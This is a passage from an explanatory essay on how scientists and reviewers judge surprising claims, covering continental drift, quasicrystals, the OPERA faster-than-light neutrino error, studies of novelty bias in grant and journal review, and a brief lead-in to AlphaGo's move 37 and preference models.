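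The most convincing magnetic profile came in 1966 from the research ship *Eltanin*, which had crossed a ridge in the far South Pacific. Walter Pitman, at Columbia University's Lamont observatory, found that the profile's two halves, one on each side of the ridge, were almost mirror images for hundreds of kilometers. Seafloor spreading at a steady speed of about 4.5 centimeters a year would produce the same pattern, including the newly discovered interval. Neil Opdyke, also at Lamont, found the same sequence of reversals in cores of deep-sea mud.

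A successful new prediction is usually a good sign, but only if the measurement could have contradicted it. Wegener's Greenland figures had also seemed to confirm a prediction, but those surveys were far too crude to detect the real motion. The *Eltanin* profile could easily have been lopsided, which would have contradicted the prediction.

### How reasonable was the rejection?

Fano and Macchia tried to calculate how probable drift should have seemed in the 1930s. They started from 5% because the idea was so speculative. They judged the evidence from climates, fossils and rocks to be nine times as likely each if drift had happened, and the fit of the coasts to be 2.25 times as likely. Against drift, they counted the lack of any direct measurement of movement and the success of Pratt's model. Together, these give a likelihood ratio of 81, which raises the probability of drift from 5% to 81%.

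That result depends heavily on the three nines, which Fano and Macchia chose long after geologists had accepted drift. If each nine is replaced with a three, the combined ratio falls to 3 and the probability to about 14%. Their rock evidence also includes the ice-sheet debris that had misled Wegener. So a geologist in 1930 could reasonably have thought drift was false. But even a 14% probability was enough to justify further work, and Fano and Macchia's more cautious conclusion is that drift was at least worth pursuing.

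Critics were right to reject the forces Wegener proposed and his estimate of Greenland's speed. Jeffreys was also right that continents cannot plow through the ocean floor. In the modern theory, they ride on plates that include the sea floor. But these objections did not show that the continents had stayed where they were, and the glacial debris in the southern continents still needed an explanation. American geologists also accepted sunken land bridges on less evidence than they had demanded from Wegener. Jeffreys held out longest, still rejecting sea-floor spreading in the 1976 edition of his textbook, ten years after the *Eltanin* profile.

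Morley's referee had reason to doubt an idea that rested on three disputed claims. But Morley had given a speed and suggested checking it by dating rocks at widely spaced points in the Pacific and counting the reversals between them. The referee's remarks, as Morley quoted them, mentioned neither the speed nor the check.

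## Quasicrystals and faster-than-light neutrinos: two impossible measurements, one correct

On September 23, 2011, a team of physicists announced that they had apparently measured neutrinos traveling faster than light. Twelve days later, the Israeli materials scientist Dan Shechtman won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for a measurement that many crystallographers had once considered just as impossible. Wegener's surveys of Greenland had been crude, but these two measurements came from skilled people with precise instruments who had already looked for the obvious errors. Shechtman was right, but the neutrinos had not traveled faster than light, and the physicists' error came from a fault in a cable.

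### A pattern with tenfold symmetry

In 1982 Shechtman was on sabbatical at the US National Bureau of Standards, studying alloys of aluminum and manganese that he had cooled very quickly. On April 8 he sent a beam of electrons through one of them. When atoms are arranged in an orderly way, the electron waves they scatter reinforce one another in certain directions and cancel in the rest, which produces sharp spots. Glass, whose atoms are disordered, produces only blurred rings.

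Shechtman's spots were sharp, but the pattern looked the same after a tenth of a turn. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Discovery of Quasicrystals* (2011), he wrote "10 Fold ???" in his notebook. Diffraction patterns like this always look the same after half a turn, so a material with fivefold symmetry gives a tenfold pattern. He then tilted the sample and found more fivefold axes, along with threefold and twofold ones, at the angles of an icosahedron, the regular solid with twenty triangular faces.

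Since 1784, crystallographers had explained crystals as a small block of atoms that repeats in every direction. The positions of the repeats form a *lattice*, and no lattice can have fivefold or tenfold symmetry. The proof starts from three basic steps that, taken in whole numbers, lead from any lattice point to every other. A rotation that leaves the lattice unchanged must turn each step into a whole-number combination of the three. The matrix that describes the rotation in terms of these steps therefore contains only whole numbers, so its diagonal entries add up to a whole number.

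That sum, called the trace, is the same whatever axes one uses to describe the rotation. With ordinary perpendicular axes, the trace of a rotation by an angle θ is

1 + 2 cos θ

If a rotation by θ maps a lattice onto itself, 1 + 2 cos θ must be a whole number. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so 2 cos θ can only be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. These values correspond to rotations of 180°, 120°, 90°, 60° and 360°, or twofold, threefold, fourfold, sixfold and onefold symmetry. For a fifth of a turn, 1 + 2 cos θ is about 1.618, and for a tenth it is about 2.618, so a lattice can't have fivefold or tenfold symmetry.

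The proof is correct, and Shechtman's alloy did not refute it. The mistake was the further assumption that only a repeating lattice is orderly enough to produce sharp spots. Physics Today's *Nobel Prize in Chemistry honors the discovery of quasicrystals* (2011) describes this as the accepted view in 1982.

An arrangement can follow an exact rule without ever repeating. Let L be a long gap between atoms and S a short one. Start with L, then replace every L with LS and every S with L, again and again:

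L → LS → LSL → LSLLS → LSLLSLSL

The ratio of long gaps to short ones approaches the golden ratio, 1.618..., which cannot be written as a ratio of whole numbers. If the sequence repeated, the ratio would approach one that can, so the sequence never repeats, although the rule determines every gap. A row of atoms spaced this way also produces sharp spots.

A well-read evaluator could have known from published work that sharp diffraction spots do not prove that a structure repeats. In 1974 the mathematician Roger Penrose described a tiling of the plane that has fivefold symmetry and never repeats. In 1982, the year of Shechtman's observation, the crystallographer Alan Mackay published an experiment in which light diffracted by an image of the tiling's corners formed separate spots. Few metallurgists are likely to have read either paper.

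### Twins, a rejection and better samples

The fivefold pattern also had an ordinary explanation. Crystals often grow as *twins*, several crystals joined at fixed angles, and five of them arranged around an axis can together produce such a pattern. Shechtman was familiar with twinning and thought his sample looked nothing like it. In a twinned sample, a beam narrow enough to pass through only one crystal should give an ordinary pattern, but in his alloy the fivefold symmetry persisted in regions as small as about 10 nanometers, the smallest his team examined.

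It still took Shechtman more than two years to publish. The *Journal of Applied Physics* rejected his first paper because it would not interest the physicists who read the journal, as Banks (2011) reports in *Quasicrystal discovery bags 2011 chemistry Nobel*. An editor could make that judgment without deciding whether the result was true. *Physical Review Letters* received a paper by Shechtman, Ilan Blech, Denis Gratias and John Cahn in October 1984 and printed it in November. On December 24 the same journal published a theory by Dov Levine and Paul Steinhardt, who drew on the work on Penrose's tiling and introduced the name *quasicrystal*. The quasicrystal therefore had a theory within weeks of its publication, whereas supporters of continental drift had waited decades for an adequate mechanism.

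The most prominent opponent was Linus Pauling, who had won a Nobel Prize in Chemistry and helped found the study of crystal structures. According to Math Science History's *Quasicrystals*, he told a conference that there were "no quasi-crystals, just quasi-scientists." In 1985 he proposed instead that the alloy consisted of twinned cubic crystals with more than a thousand atoms in each repeating block, and in 1987 he proposed a different block with 820 atoms.

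Pauling's idea had merit, because a crystal with a large enough repeating block can closely imitate a quasicrystal. Repeating LSLLS forever gives a ratio of 3 to 2 between long and short gaps, repeating LSLLSLSL gives 5 to 3, and longer blocks can bring the ratio as close to 1.618 as we like. Such crystals exist, often in alloys with nearly the same composition as a quasicrystal, and crystallographers call them *approximants*. If the diffraction spots are slightly blurred, Pauling could choose a block that fits them, but sharper spots in the same positions require a larger block.

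Three of the discoverers replied to Pauling in *Nature* in 1986 with "Pauling's model not universally accepted" (listed in Academia Europaea's *Dan Shechtman*). The first samples could not settle well whether twinning explained the pattern, because the alloy formed only under rapid cooling and its grains were tiny. In 1987 researchers in Japan made a stable quasicrystal from aluminum, copper and iron, which could grow much larger. The diffraction spots became sharper and stayed where icosahedral symmetry required. Microscopists also looked for boundaries between twins and did not find them. Other laboratories had meanwhile made materials with eightfold, tenfold and twelvefold patterns, which twinning would also have had to explain.

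The better samples also counted against Shechtman and Blech's first explanation. They had pictured icosahedral clusters joined somewhat at random, which should blur the diffraction spots. Their measurement was correct even though this explanation was wrong. Working out fully where the atoms are took longer still, and depended on a stable quasicrystal of only two metals that appeared in 2000.

The International Union of Crystallography used to define a crystal by its repeating pattern. It now defines a crystal as any solid with "an essentially discrete diffraction diagram," meaning one with sharp spots. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out that this definition doesn't specify how the atoms must be arranged.

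### Sixty nanoseconds

Neutrinos are particles with almost no mass that pass easily through rock. Physicists built OPERA, a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, to observe neutrinos changing from one type into another. The neutrinos traveled about 730 kilometers from CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, so the team could also measure their speed.

Light would cover the distance in about 2.4 milliseconds. Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS beam*, reported that the neutrinos arrived 60.7 nanoseconds sooner than light would have, exceeding its speed by 2.48 parts in 100,000. Light travels 18 meters in 60.7 nanoseconds, far more than the 20-centimeter uncertainty in the surveyors' measurement of the route.

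The team estimated a random error of 6.9 nanoseconds and an error of 7.4 nanoseconds from its equipment and methods. The combined error is √(6.9² + 7.4²), or about 10.1 nanoseconds, so the result was six standard deviations from zero. Chance would produce a deviation that large about twice in a billion attempts, if the team's list of errors was complete.

The physicists presented the result cautiously. They had designed the analysis to hide the answer until they finished, then spent months looking for a fault. They said, truthfully, that they had found none. Their paper offered no theoretical interpretation, and at a public seminar they asked other physicists to examine the work. In a press release that day, CERN said that a change to Einstein's theory was an unlikely explanation and called for independent measurements. Its research director, Sergio Bertolucci, spoke of "an apparently unbelievable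 result."

One possible source of error was the length of the proton pulses that produced the neutrinos. Each pulse lasted 10.5 microseconds, more than 170 times the amount by which the neutrinos seemed to arrive early, and nobody could tell when in the pulse a given neutrino had started. The team had to compare the shape of the pulses with the arrival times of more than 15,000 neutrinos. In October and November 2011, CERN sent pulses only 3 nanoseconds long, which let the team match each neutrino to its own pulse. Twenty neutrinos measured this way appeared early by about the same amount. This ruled out a mistake in the matching, but the team had used the same clock, so a clock error was still possible.

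### The check from 1987

Anyone could have made another check on the first day. In February 1987 astronomers saw a star explode about 168,000 light years away, and three underground detectors recorded a burst of some two dozen neutrinos from it. At OPERA's excess speed, those neutrinos should have arrived ahead of the light by

168,000 years × 0.0000248 ≈ 4.2 years

The supernova's neutrinos arrived about three hours before its light. *Challenges Confronting Superluminal Neutrino Models* (2011) gives 7:35 universal time for the neutrinos and 10:40 for the first photograph of the explosion. Neutrinos don't need to travel faster than light to arrive first, because they leave a collapsing star at once, while the light escapes only when the blast reaches the surface. If the whole lead were due to speed, the neutrinos would have exceeded the speed of light by about 2 parts in a billion, an excess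 roughly 12,000 times smaller than OPERA's. The OPERA team cited this limit in its own paper.

However, *Interpreting OPERA results on superluminal neutrino* (2011) notes that the supernova limits don't apply directly to the CERN measurement, since neutrinos might exceed the speed of light only at high energies. The supernova neutrinos had energies of roughly 10 to 40 million electron volts (MeV), whereas those in the CERN beam averaged about 17,000 MeV.

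Alexandre, Ellis and Mavromatos (2011), in *On the Possibility of Superluminal Neutrino Propagation*, examined how steeply the speed would have to rise with energy. OPERA had divided some of its neutrinos into two groups, with average energies of about 13,000 and 43,000 MeV. If the speed rose steeply with energy, the second group should have been much earlier than the first. The table shows three possibilities, each assuming that neutrinos at 28,000 MeV, the average energy of the two groups together, had the excess speed OPERA reported.

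| Excess speed | 10 MeV supernova neutrinos beat light by | 20 MeV supernova neutrinos beat 10 MeV ones by | OPERA's high-energy group beats its low-energy group by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same at every energy | 4 years | 0 | 0 |
| Proportional to energy | 13 hours | 13 hours | 65 ns |
| Proportional to energy squared | 17 seconds | 50 seconds | 130 ns |
| Observed | about 3 hours at most | whole burst lasted about 13 seconds | 14 ± 26 ns |

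Each of the three possibilities conflicts with at least one observation. A steeper rise would fit the supernova data better but OPERA's two groups worse. The only remaining option was a neutrino speed that jumped somewhere between the supernova's energy range and OPERA's, and was nearly constant above the jump.

A week after the announcement, Cohen and Glashow (2011) closed most of that gap in *New Constraints on Neutrino Velocities*. A charged particle that moves through water faster than light does in water gives off light and loses energy. Cohen and Glashow calculated that a neutrino moving faster than light in empty space would likewise give off electron-positron pairs, losing about three-quarters of its energy each time. At OPERA's speed, few if any neutrinos would reach Italy with more than 12,500 MeV, but about half of the neutrinos in OPERA's energy comparison had more than 20,000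 MeV. The calculation relies on standard particle physics, so someone willing to give up enough of that physics could still reject the conclusion. By the end of September 2011, though, a believer in the result had to explain away both the 1987 burst and the energies that OPERA itself had measured.

### A clock that ran late

The error came from a loose fiber-optic connector. A satellite receiver on the surface sent a pulse of light every millisecond through 8.3 kilometers of optical fiber to OPERA's master clock underground. The loose connector, at the clock end, let less light through, and the electronics took longer to register the dimmer pulses. This set the clock about 73 nanoseconds late, so it recorded the neutrinos as arriving too early.

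The team had measured the delay in the fiber in 2006 and 2007, got the same result both times, and used it for its data from 2009 to 2011. In December 2011 it repeated the measurement and got a delay 73.2 nanoseconds longer. Technicians reconnected the fiber properly before the end of the year, and the delay returned to its old value. By mid-February 2012 the team had traced the extra delay to the poor connection. It also found that an oscillator ran slightly fast, which made some neutrinos look up to 74 nanoseconds late and partly offset the error from the fiber. After both corrections, the neutrinos appeared only 6.5 nanoseconds early, which was within the margin of error.

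After finding the loose connector in December, physicists still had to establish whether it had been loose for three years. Agafonova, Antonioli and colleagues (2012), in *Determination of a time-shift in the OPERA set-up*, dated the fault using muons from cosmic rays, which were independent of CERN. Between 2007 and March 2012, 306 of these muons had passed horizontally through both OPERA and LVD, another detector about 160 meters away in the same laboratory. The travel time between the detectors should have stayed the same from year to year, but the difference between their clocks shifted by 73 nanoseconds, give or take 9, in August 2008 and shifted back after December 2011. LVD's clocks had remained stable, so the shift came from OPERA. The detectors had recorded most of these muons before September 2011, so the physicists could have discovered the shift before the announcement if they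 had compared the records.

ICARUS, a third detector at Gran Sasso, was also running during the short pulses of 2011, from which OPERA had seen 20 neutrinos arrive early. Antonello, Aprili and colleagues (2012), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector at the CNGS beam*, reported seven neutrinos from the same run. They arrived on average 0.3 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, with a combined error of about 10 nanoseconds. Seven neutrinos could outweigh OPERA's 15,000 because a larger sample reduces random error but does not correct a late clock.

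The timing of ICARUS was only partly independent of OPERA's, although CERN described it as independent. ICARUS used the same satellite link between the two laboratories and OPERA's survey of the distance, but it had its own electronics and its own route for the timing signal from the surface to the detector. Its result therefore suggested that the shared parts were sound and that the fault was in equipment only OPERA used. In new runs in May 2012, four experiments at Gran Sasso, including OPERA, measured neutrino speeds consistent with the speed of light.

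### What told them apart

Both results contradicted accepted theory, but only OPERA's also contradicted other measurements. If its neutrinos were really that fast, the simplest reading of the 1987 supernova's neutrino burst would have to be wrong. Shechtman's result didn't require any earlier observation to be wrong. Crystallographers had studied a great many repeating crystals, which showed that repetition is common but not that every orderly solid repeats. Someone judging his result in 1982 could have seen that it conflicted only with a theorem about lattices combined with an untested belief that order requires a lattice.

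OPERA's six-standard-deviation result was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the main danger was an unnoticed fault. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 100 measurements as complicated as OPERA's has a hidden fault that produces a result like this one. The likelihood ratio in favor of faster-than-light neutrinos is then at most about 100, even if the result is sixty standard deviations from zero. Starting odds of one in a million would improve only to about one in 10,000. A second measurement can improve them much further, but only if the same fault could not affect it. OPERA's repeat in November did little to rule out a faulty clock, whereas metallurgists elsewhere could check for quasicrystals by melting their own alloys and examining them in their own microscopes.

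In both cases, the wrong explanation also needed more and more adjustment as the data improved. Pauling had to change his repeating block, and twinning had to account for one new symmetry after another. The ordinary explanation of OPERA's result instead became more specific. It began as a suspicion that something was wrong, and within six months it had narrowed to a particular connector that caused a delay of the right size. Muon records soon showed that the delay had been present in the right years. This sign takes time to appear, however. In November 2011 OPERA's result had just survived a serious test, and in 1985 nobody yet had the samples that would count most heavily against Pauling.

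Most physicists seem never to have believed OPERA's result. Bertolucci said in June 2012 that the outcome was "what we all expected deep down." They still tested the result, unlike the physicists who had thought Lord Rayleigh's hydrogen experiment not worth repeating. The first test took about two weeks of CERN's beam, and settling the question took less than nine months.

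## A grant competition with randomly assigned reviewers, and what journal records add

Historians choose cases like continental drift and the OPERA neutrinos because of how they ended, so these cases can't show how often evaluators reject novel work, or whether they reject it more often than other work. Measuring this requires whole sets of submissions, including the rejected ones. To get them, some researchers have run their own competitions, and others have persuaded journals to share their records.

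### Fifteen proposals for each reviewer

Boudreau and colleagues built their experiment into a real grant program at an American medical school. An open call for ideas about hormone-related disease brought in 150 proposals. Each had a single author, ran to about six pages, and needed only a hypothesis and an approach at this stage. The best twelve won $2,500 each, and $1 million in research grants was to follow in a second round.

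The 142 reviewers were senior and junior faculty at the school and averaged 101 publications each. Roughly a third had published on the disease, a third hadn't but had coauthored papers with someone who had, and the rest had no connection to it. Each reviewer scored the likely impact of 15 randomly assigned proposals on a scale of 1 to 10, for a total of 2,130 scores. The organizers called the process triple-blind because reviewers didn't know who the authors or the other reviewers were, and authors didn't know who was reviewing them.

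Editors and funders normally choose reviewers to suit the submission, so a low score may reflect either the work or the choice of reviewer. Random assignment lets researchers separate the two. A librarian tagged the proposals with the standard keywords that the US National Library of Medicine uses to index papers. The researchers then compared these with the keywords on each reviewer's own publications to measure how close the reviewer's work was to a proposal. The closest reviewers gave scores about one point lower than the most distant ones.

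The same keywords supplied the measure of novelty. A proposal with n keywords contains

n(n − 1)/2

pairs of keywords, so one with 12 keywords has 66 pairs. The researchers counted how many of a proposal's pairs had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of the medical literature, and ranked the proposals by that share. A straight line fitted to the scores falls by 2.67 points from the least novel proposal to the most novel. But a straight line describes the pattern poorly. At the low end, a little more novelty raised the score, and the loss came mainly from the most novel fifth.

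This result is weaker than the one about closeness, because nobody can assign novelty at random. The researchers adjusted for the author's publication record, the subject, and the proposal's length, references and figures. They had this information only for proposals from inside the university, which left 689 of the 2,130 pairs. With an average of 14 reviewers per proposal, those pairs cover about 49 proposals, so the most novel fifth may have been only about ten. Those ten would have received about 140 scores, enough to show roughly what reviewers thought of them, but ten proposals are a small sample of novel ideas.

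### Why the scores were lower

Boudreau and colleagues tested three explanations, one of which was that unfamiliar work merely makes reviewers less certain. In that case, scores for distant or novel proposals should have been more scattered, with the same average, but the study found changes in the averages and none in the scatter.

A self-interested reviewer might promote their own specialty or hold back a rival. Either motive should produce the strongest reaction to the proposals closest to the reviewer's own work, or to those both close and novel. The researchers found no unusually strong reaction to these proposals. Scores rose steadily with distance for nearly all reviewers, and the pattern did not depend on seniority or gender.

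The researchers favored *bounded rationality* as the explanation, meaning that people judge with limited knowledge and rules of thumb. On this account, a specialist notices more in a proposal than an outsider does, and many of the things they notice are flaws. Reviewers undervalue a proposal outside everything they know because they interpret it by rules that may not apply to it. This explanation fits all the results, but partly because it is flexible. If specialists had given higher scores, the researchers could have said that specialists notice more merits.

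They also admitted that they could not rule out that very novel proposals really are worse on average. They had no measure of true quality, which they noted is hard to judge even after the research is done. They replied that novel projects should then also vary more in quality, so the scores should have varied more too. But scores don't have to vary more just because results do. If 100 proposals each have a 5% chance of curing a disease, a well-informed reviewer would give all 100 the same score, even though the results will differ enormously. The experiment therefore shows that reviewers gave very novel proposals lower scores, but not that the scores were mistaken.

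The choice of reviewer also mattered. Ranking the proposals by the closest reviewer's score instead of everyone's average moved each proposal by about 32 places. Two unrelated rankings of 150 proposals would differ by 50 places on average, so the specialists and the wider group agreed only modestly.

### Reviewers of a robotic arm

In a field experiment with NASA, Lane, Szajnfarber and colleagues (*When Does Project Feasibility Drive Technological Innovation?*, 2023) examined which kinds of expertise make reviewers cautious. They recruited evaluators through Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for contract work, and randomly assigned them designs from a set of 101 for a space robot's arm. Designing the arm requires knowledge of both robotics and aerospace. Evaluators rated each design's novelty, feasibility and overall quality.

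People who knew only one of the two fields gave feasibility nearly 30% more weight than outsiders did when they judged overall quality. This preference was weaker in people who knew both fields. They were just as critical of feasibility, but they commented more on how the parts worked together, while single-field experts wrote more about individual components.

The published version, *Beyond feasibility filters* (2026), covers 354 evaluators, compared with 374 in the working paper. Evaluators who knew both fields rated the designs as more novel than single-field experts did, and about equally feasible. People from neighboring fields gave higher ratings for both novelty and feasibility, which the paper interprets as openness combined with less rigor. It recommends using single-field experts to screen for feasibility and people who know both fields to look for promising combinations. If the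 single-field experts go first and also judge overall quality, designs they underrate would never reach the people who know both fields.

The experiment assigned designs at random, but not expertise, so people who have learned two fields may also differ from others in other ways. It also measured only opinions of the designs, so the higher novelty ratings could be more accurate or just more generous.

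### Journals that accepted more novel papers

Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, found an advantage for novel work in about 27,000 submissions to 49 journals. Two were the biology journals *Cell* and *Cell Reports*, and the other 47 were in the physical sciences. The average acceptance rate was 32%, and editors accepted the most novel fifth of manuscripts 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth.

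They measured novelty by the journals that a manuscript cites together. For each pair of journals they calculated

z = (observed − expected) / SD

where *observed* is how often that year's papers cited both, *expected* is how often they would if citations fell at random, and SD is the standard deviation of the random result. If chance predicts 100 joint citations with a standard deviation of 10, and the literature has 60, z is −4 and the pair is unusual. A manuscript counted as novel if its most unusual pairs were very unusual, and as conventional if its typical pair was common. It could be both, and that was usually the best combination. The most conventional fifth had an advantage of 19.9 points, more than three times the advantage for novelty, although *Cell* was an exception.

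Most of the preference for novelty came from editors. They were more likely to send the most novel manuscripts to reviewers. Among manuscripts that reviewers had liked equally well, editors accepted the most novel 7 percentage points more often than the least novel, and 18 points more often at *Cell*. Reviewers showed no strong preference across all the journals, though they somewhat favored novel work at the physical science journals. The fairest comparison with the grant competition is therefore between reviewers. Grant reviewers marked down very novel proposals, while journal reviewers were roughly neutral about novel papers.

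Missing records may explain part of the editors' preference. The researchers took each manuscript's references from its published version, so they had to leave out most manuscripts that were never published. At *Cell*, they could not trace 46% of rejected submissions, compared with 5% of accepted ones. Of the 44,350 submissions to the physical science journals, 6,785 remained in the analysis.

Untraced rejections could produce about the gap the researchers reported even if the journals had no preference for novelty. Suppose the journals accept 20% of both novel and conventional manuscripts. The researchers trace every accepted paper, but only 60% of the conventional rejects and 45% of the novel ones, because novel rejects are harder to publish elsewhere. The acceptance rates will then appear to be 29% for conventional work and 36% for novel work. The rates in this example are invented, and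 nobody knows whether novel rejects are in fact harder to trace. The researchers did check a subset of *Cell* submissions using the original manuscripts and again found that novelty predicted acceptance. This makes it unlikely that changes during revision produced the result, but it doesn't account for the rejected papers they couldn't trace.

### Before and after the results

If the difference between grants and journals is real, it could be because grant panels judge work before the results are in and journals judge it afterward. *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2021) makes this argument with a mathematical model of how reviewers value research at each stage. A result can change people's minds only if they doubted it at the start. A scientist who believes in an unlikely idea has no results to show a grant panel yet, but can later show a journal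 the data.

Suppose a positive result would be worth 10 points to a field because it would be surprising, and a negative one would be worth 1. The scientist thinks a positive result has a 60% chance, and the grant panel thinks 10%. The scientist therefore expects the project to yield 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4 points, while the panel expects 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 and prefers a routine project worth 3. If the scientist does the experiment anyway and succeeds, a journal editor receives a result worth 10. The panel can thus reject a project whose result the editor would welcome, even if they share the same beliefs and value surprise equally. The panel may also be right about the odds, since journals mainly receive projects that produced something.

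The two measures of novelty also differ, because an unusual pair of keywords reflects a study's subject and method, while an unusual pair of cited journals reflects the reading behind it. Neither measures whether an idea contradicts accepted views. OPERA's paper on neutrinos probably cited the journals that neutrino papers usually cite, so it might have scored as routine. Reviewers also may not notice the novelty being measured. *Does familiarity with an idea bias its evaluation?* treats an idea's novelty by shared standards as independent of its novelty to a particular person, since a manager may know an original idea well because their own team had it.

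The stage of work is a better explanation than the difference in measures. The model gives a reason for reviewers to change their minds, but it isn't obvious how using different measures would turn a penalty into a preference. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to apply a single measure to the same ideas, first as proposals and later as papers.

### The fourteen most-cited papers

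The best-known evidence against journals is a 2014 study by Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero. They traced 1,008 manuscripts submitted about ten years earlier to three leading medical journals, the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *BMJ* and *The Lancet*. According to Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance* (2014), the three journals accepted 62, and other journals eventually published 757 of the rest. The 14 papers that later received the most citations had all been rejected.

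This sounds damning until one counts the rejected papers. They made up 757 of the 819 that were eventually published, or 92%. If citations had nothing to do with the journals' decisions, the chance that all of the top 14 would be rejects is

(757/819) × (756/818) × ... × (744/806) ≈ 0.33

or about one in three. Chance alone would put only about one accepted paper in the top 14. The number 14 is also where the run happened to end. Clancy, in *What does peer review know?*, points out that the journals did accept the fifteenth. Among the top 15, chance predicts 1.1 accepted papers, and there was one.

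The finding counts against the idea that these journals were good at spotting the papers that would later rank highest. If an accepted paper had been five times as likely as a rejected one to take each of the top 14 places, rejected papers would have taken all 14 less than 1% of the time. If it had been only twice as likely, this would have happened about 12% of the time, which is not especially surprising.

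Larger studies find a modest ability of that kind. Clancy describes an analysis of more than 100,000 projects funded by the National Institutes of Health. Proposals with the very best review scores were about twice as likely to produce an extremely highly cited paper as those at the tenth percentile. In 2009 the US government's economic stimulus paid for some projects that the agency would normally have turned down. These projects had a 4% chance of producing one of the agency's most-cited papers, compared with 7% for projects it had funded in the usual way. At four economics journals, even rejected papers later earned more citations if they had received better reviews.

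In the medical sample, too, accepted papers were cited more on average than rejected ones. Some of that gap may come from appearing in a famous journal. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* reduces this problem by comparing rejected papers with other papers in the journals that eventually published them. The rejected papers received about 40% as many citations as the typical paper in the same journal, so the earlier rejections had not been random.

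Citations, however, measure how much a paper is used, not whether it is true or original. A paper on a common method may collect thousands of citations, and a medical journal can reasonably refuse an excellent laboratory study that its readers, mostly doctors, would not use. The top 14 rejected papers were not necessarily unconventional. They had also found publishers, and according to Clancy none of the highly cited papers took more than 500 days to find one. The other 189 rejected manuscripts either changed beyond recognition or disappeared. If the journals suppressed an important idea, it is more likely to be among those 189.

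### Rejection before review

Editors had rejected 12 of the 14 papers without sending them to reviewers. That is also close to what chance would give, since editors had rejected more than 70% of all submissions this way, but it shows how much of the selection happens before peer review.

Zhang, LaBerge and colleagues (2026), in *Editorial and peer review dynamics at elite general science journals*, give the fullest account of this stage, from 110,303 submissions to *Science* and *Science Advances*. *Science* asks a board of outside scientists for a quick opinion on most manuscripts before its editors decide which to send for full review. The Science and Humanity Lab's *Five years of submissions to Science and Science Advances* gives the numbers for *Science*:

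| Stage | Manuscripts | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 68,047 | 100% |
| Sent to the advisory board | 47,292 | 69.5% |
| Sent for peer review | 11,845 | 17.4% |
| Accepted | 4,181 | 6.1% |

About 88% of the manuscripts that failed never reached a peer reviewer. Those that did had better than a one-in-three chance of acceptance.

Editorial screening was also more closely associated than peer review with who the authors were. Manuscripts from the most prestigious institutions did much better at screening, even after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for subject, team size and region. Their advantage was only about a third as large in peer review. This might be because reviewers pay more attention to the research itself, or because screening had already removed many of the weaker manuscripts, so the remaining ones from prestigious and other institutions were more alike.

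The records don't include a measure of novelty. Zhang told the University of Vermont that he did not know how much differences in novelty and quality, rather than the authors' status, explained the results. *Cell*'s editors favored novel manuscripts at the same stage, and *Science*'s editors may do so too, since it competes for striking results. Peer reviewers didn't score the manuscripts that the editors rejected, so we can't tell from the records how many of those rejections were mistakes.

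### How disagreement becomes rejection

Reviewers disagree about most things they read. In the medical school competition, differences between proposals accounted for only 26% of the variation in scores, and differences between reviewers accounted for another 19%. Whether a disputed idea is published or funded therefore depends on how editors or funders combine the reviewers' opinions.

Wayne Johnson and Devon Proudfoot found that novel ideas can divide people more than familiar ones. The University of Utah's *The fate of novel ideas* describes two of their five studies. In one, volunteers rated the novelty of business pitches from the television show *Shark Tank*, and a second group judged the value of the 250 most novel and the 250 least novel. Opinions varied more about the novel pitches. In the other, opinions also varied more about novel films at the Sundance festival, whose audiences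 include critics and people in the industry. Johnson argues that people have fewer shared points of comparison for something new, so each relies more on personal knowledge and taste.

People then took the disagreement as a bad sign. Swift reports in *We already knew there's a bias against creativity* that it made them less willing to invest. An idea could therefore lose support because it was new, even if its average rating was no lower.

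Unlike Johnson and Proudfoot, neither Boudreau and colleagues nor Teplitskiy and colleagues found more disagreement about novel scientific work. The journal study's measure was crude, since it reduced each review to positive or negative, but the grant competition used a ten-point scale. Perhaps scientists trained on the same models agree more than film audiences do, including about which odd proposals to mark down. So the effect Johnson and Proudfoot found may matter less in science than in business or the arts.

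Smith, Kennard and colleagues (2025), in *How Values and Uncertainty Shape Scientific Advance in Peer Review*, used language models and close reading to analyze 80,000 reviews of 28,000 manuscripts in engineering and the life sciences. They found that conflicting reviews increased uncertainty about a manuscript, and that editors tended to respond by siding with the most negative reviewer.

The table shows how this affects two manuscripts whose reviewer scores would average 7 out of 10. The scores follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1 point for one manuscript and 2 points for the other.

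| Rule for acceptance | Reviewers mostly agree (1 point) | Reviewers disagree (2 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of three scores is at least 6 | 96% | 81% |
| Lowest of three scores is at least 6 | 60% | 33% |
| Lowest of five scores is at least 6 | 42% | 16% |

An editor who follows the lowest score will reject the disputed manuscript two times out of three. Asking two more reviewers makes rejection more likely, because each might give a low score. Averaging the scores gives the manuscript a better chance and reduces the effect of any one reviewer's bad day. But averaging can't remove an error that all the reviewers share, such as a habit of undervaluing novel proposals.

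An editor is sometimes right to side with the harshest reviewer, because one person may notice a fatal mistake that two others missed. The medical school's specialists may have given lower scores for that reason. When a reviewer points out a mistake, the editor can check it. A low opinion without a specific fault is much weaker evidence, and the referee who thought Morley's idea suitable for conversation over martinis gave little more than that.

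Johnson advises asking what each critic is comparing the idea with. In 2010 he led a US Army unit that cleared roadside bombs in Afghanistan. It used methods developed in Iraq, where soldiers searched from inside armored vehicles with radar and other equipment. In Afghanistan the bombs were often homemade fertilizer explosives buried in dirt roads, and the equipment rarely found them. Johnson proposed that soldiers get out and look for signs of digging. Some colleagues called the idea brilliant, while others doubted that he would survive two weeks. He said the doubters were thinking of Iraq, where it would have been a terrible idea. By his account, the new tactics worked far better, but the Army didn't teach them around the world until five years later.

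## AlphaGo's move 37 and preference models: learning from results or from approval

The reviewers in the grant competition never found out which proposals deserved a high score. The makers of a Go program have an easier job, because every game ends with a winner. On March 10, 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move that looked wrong to expert commentators. One part of the program had learned from human moves and another from who won, and the second part prevailed. The preference models that developers use to train AI assistants learn from people's choices, with no equivalent of a game's result to learn from.

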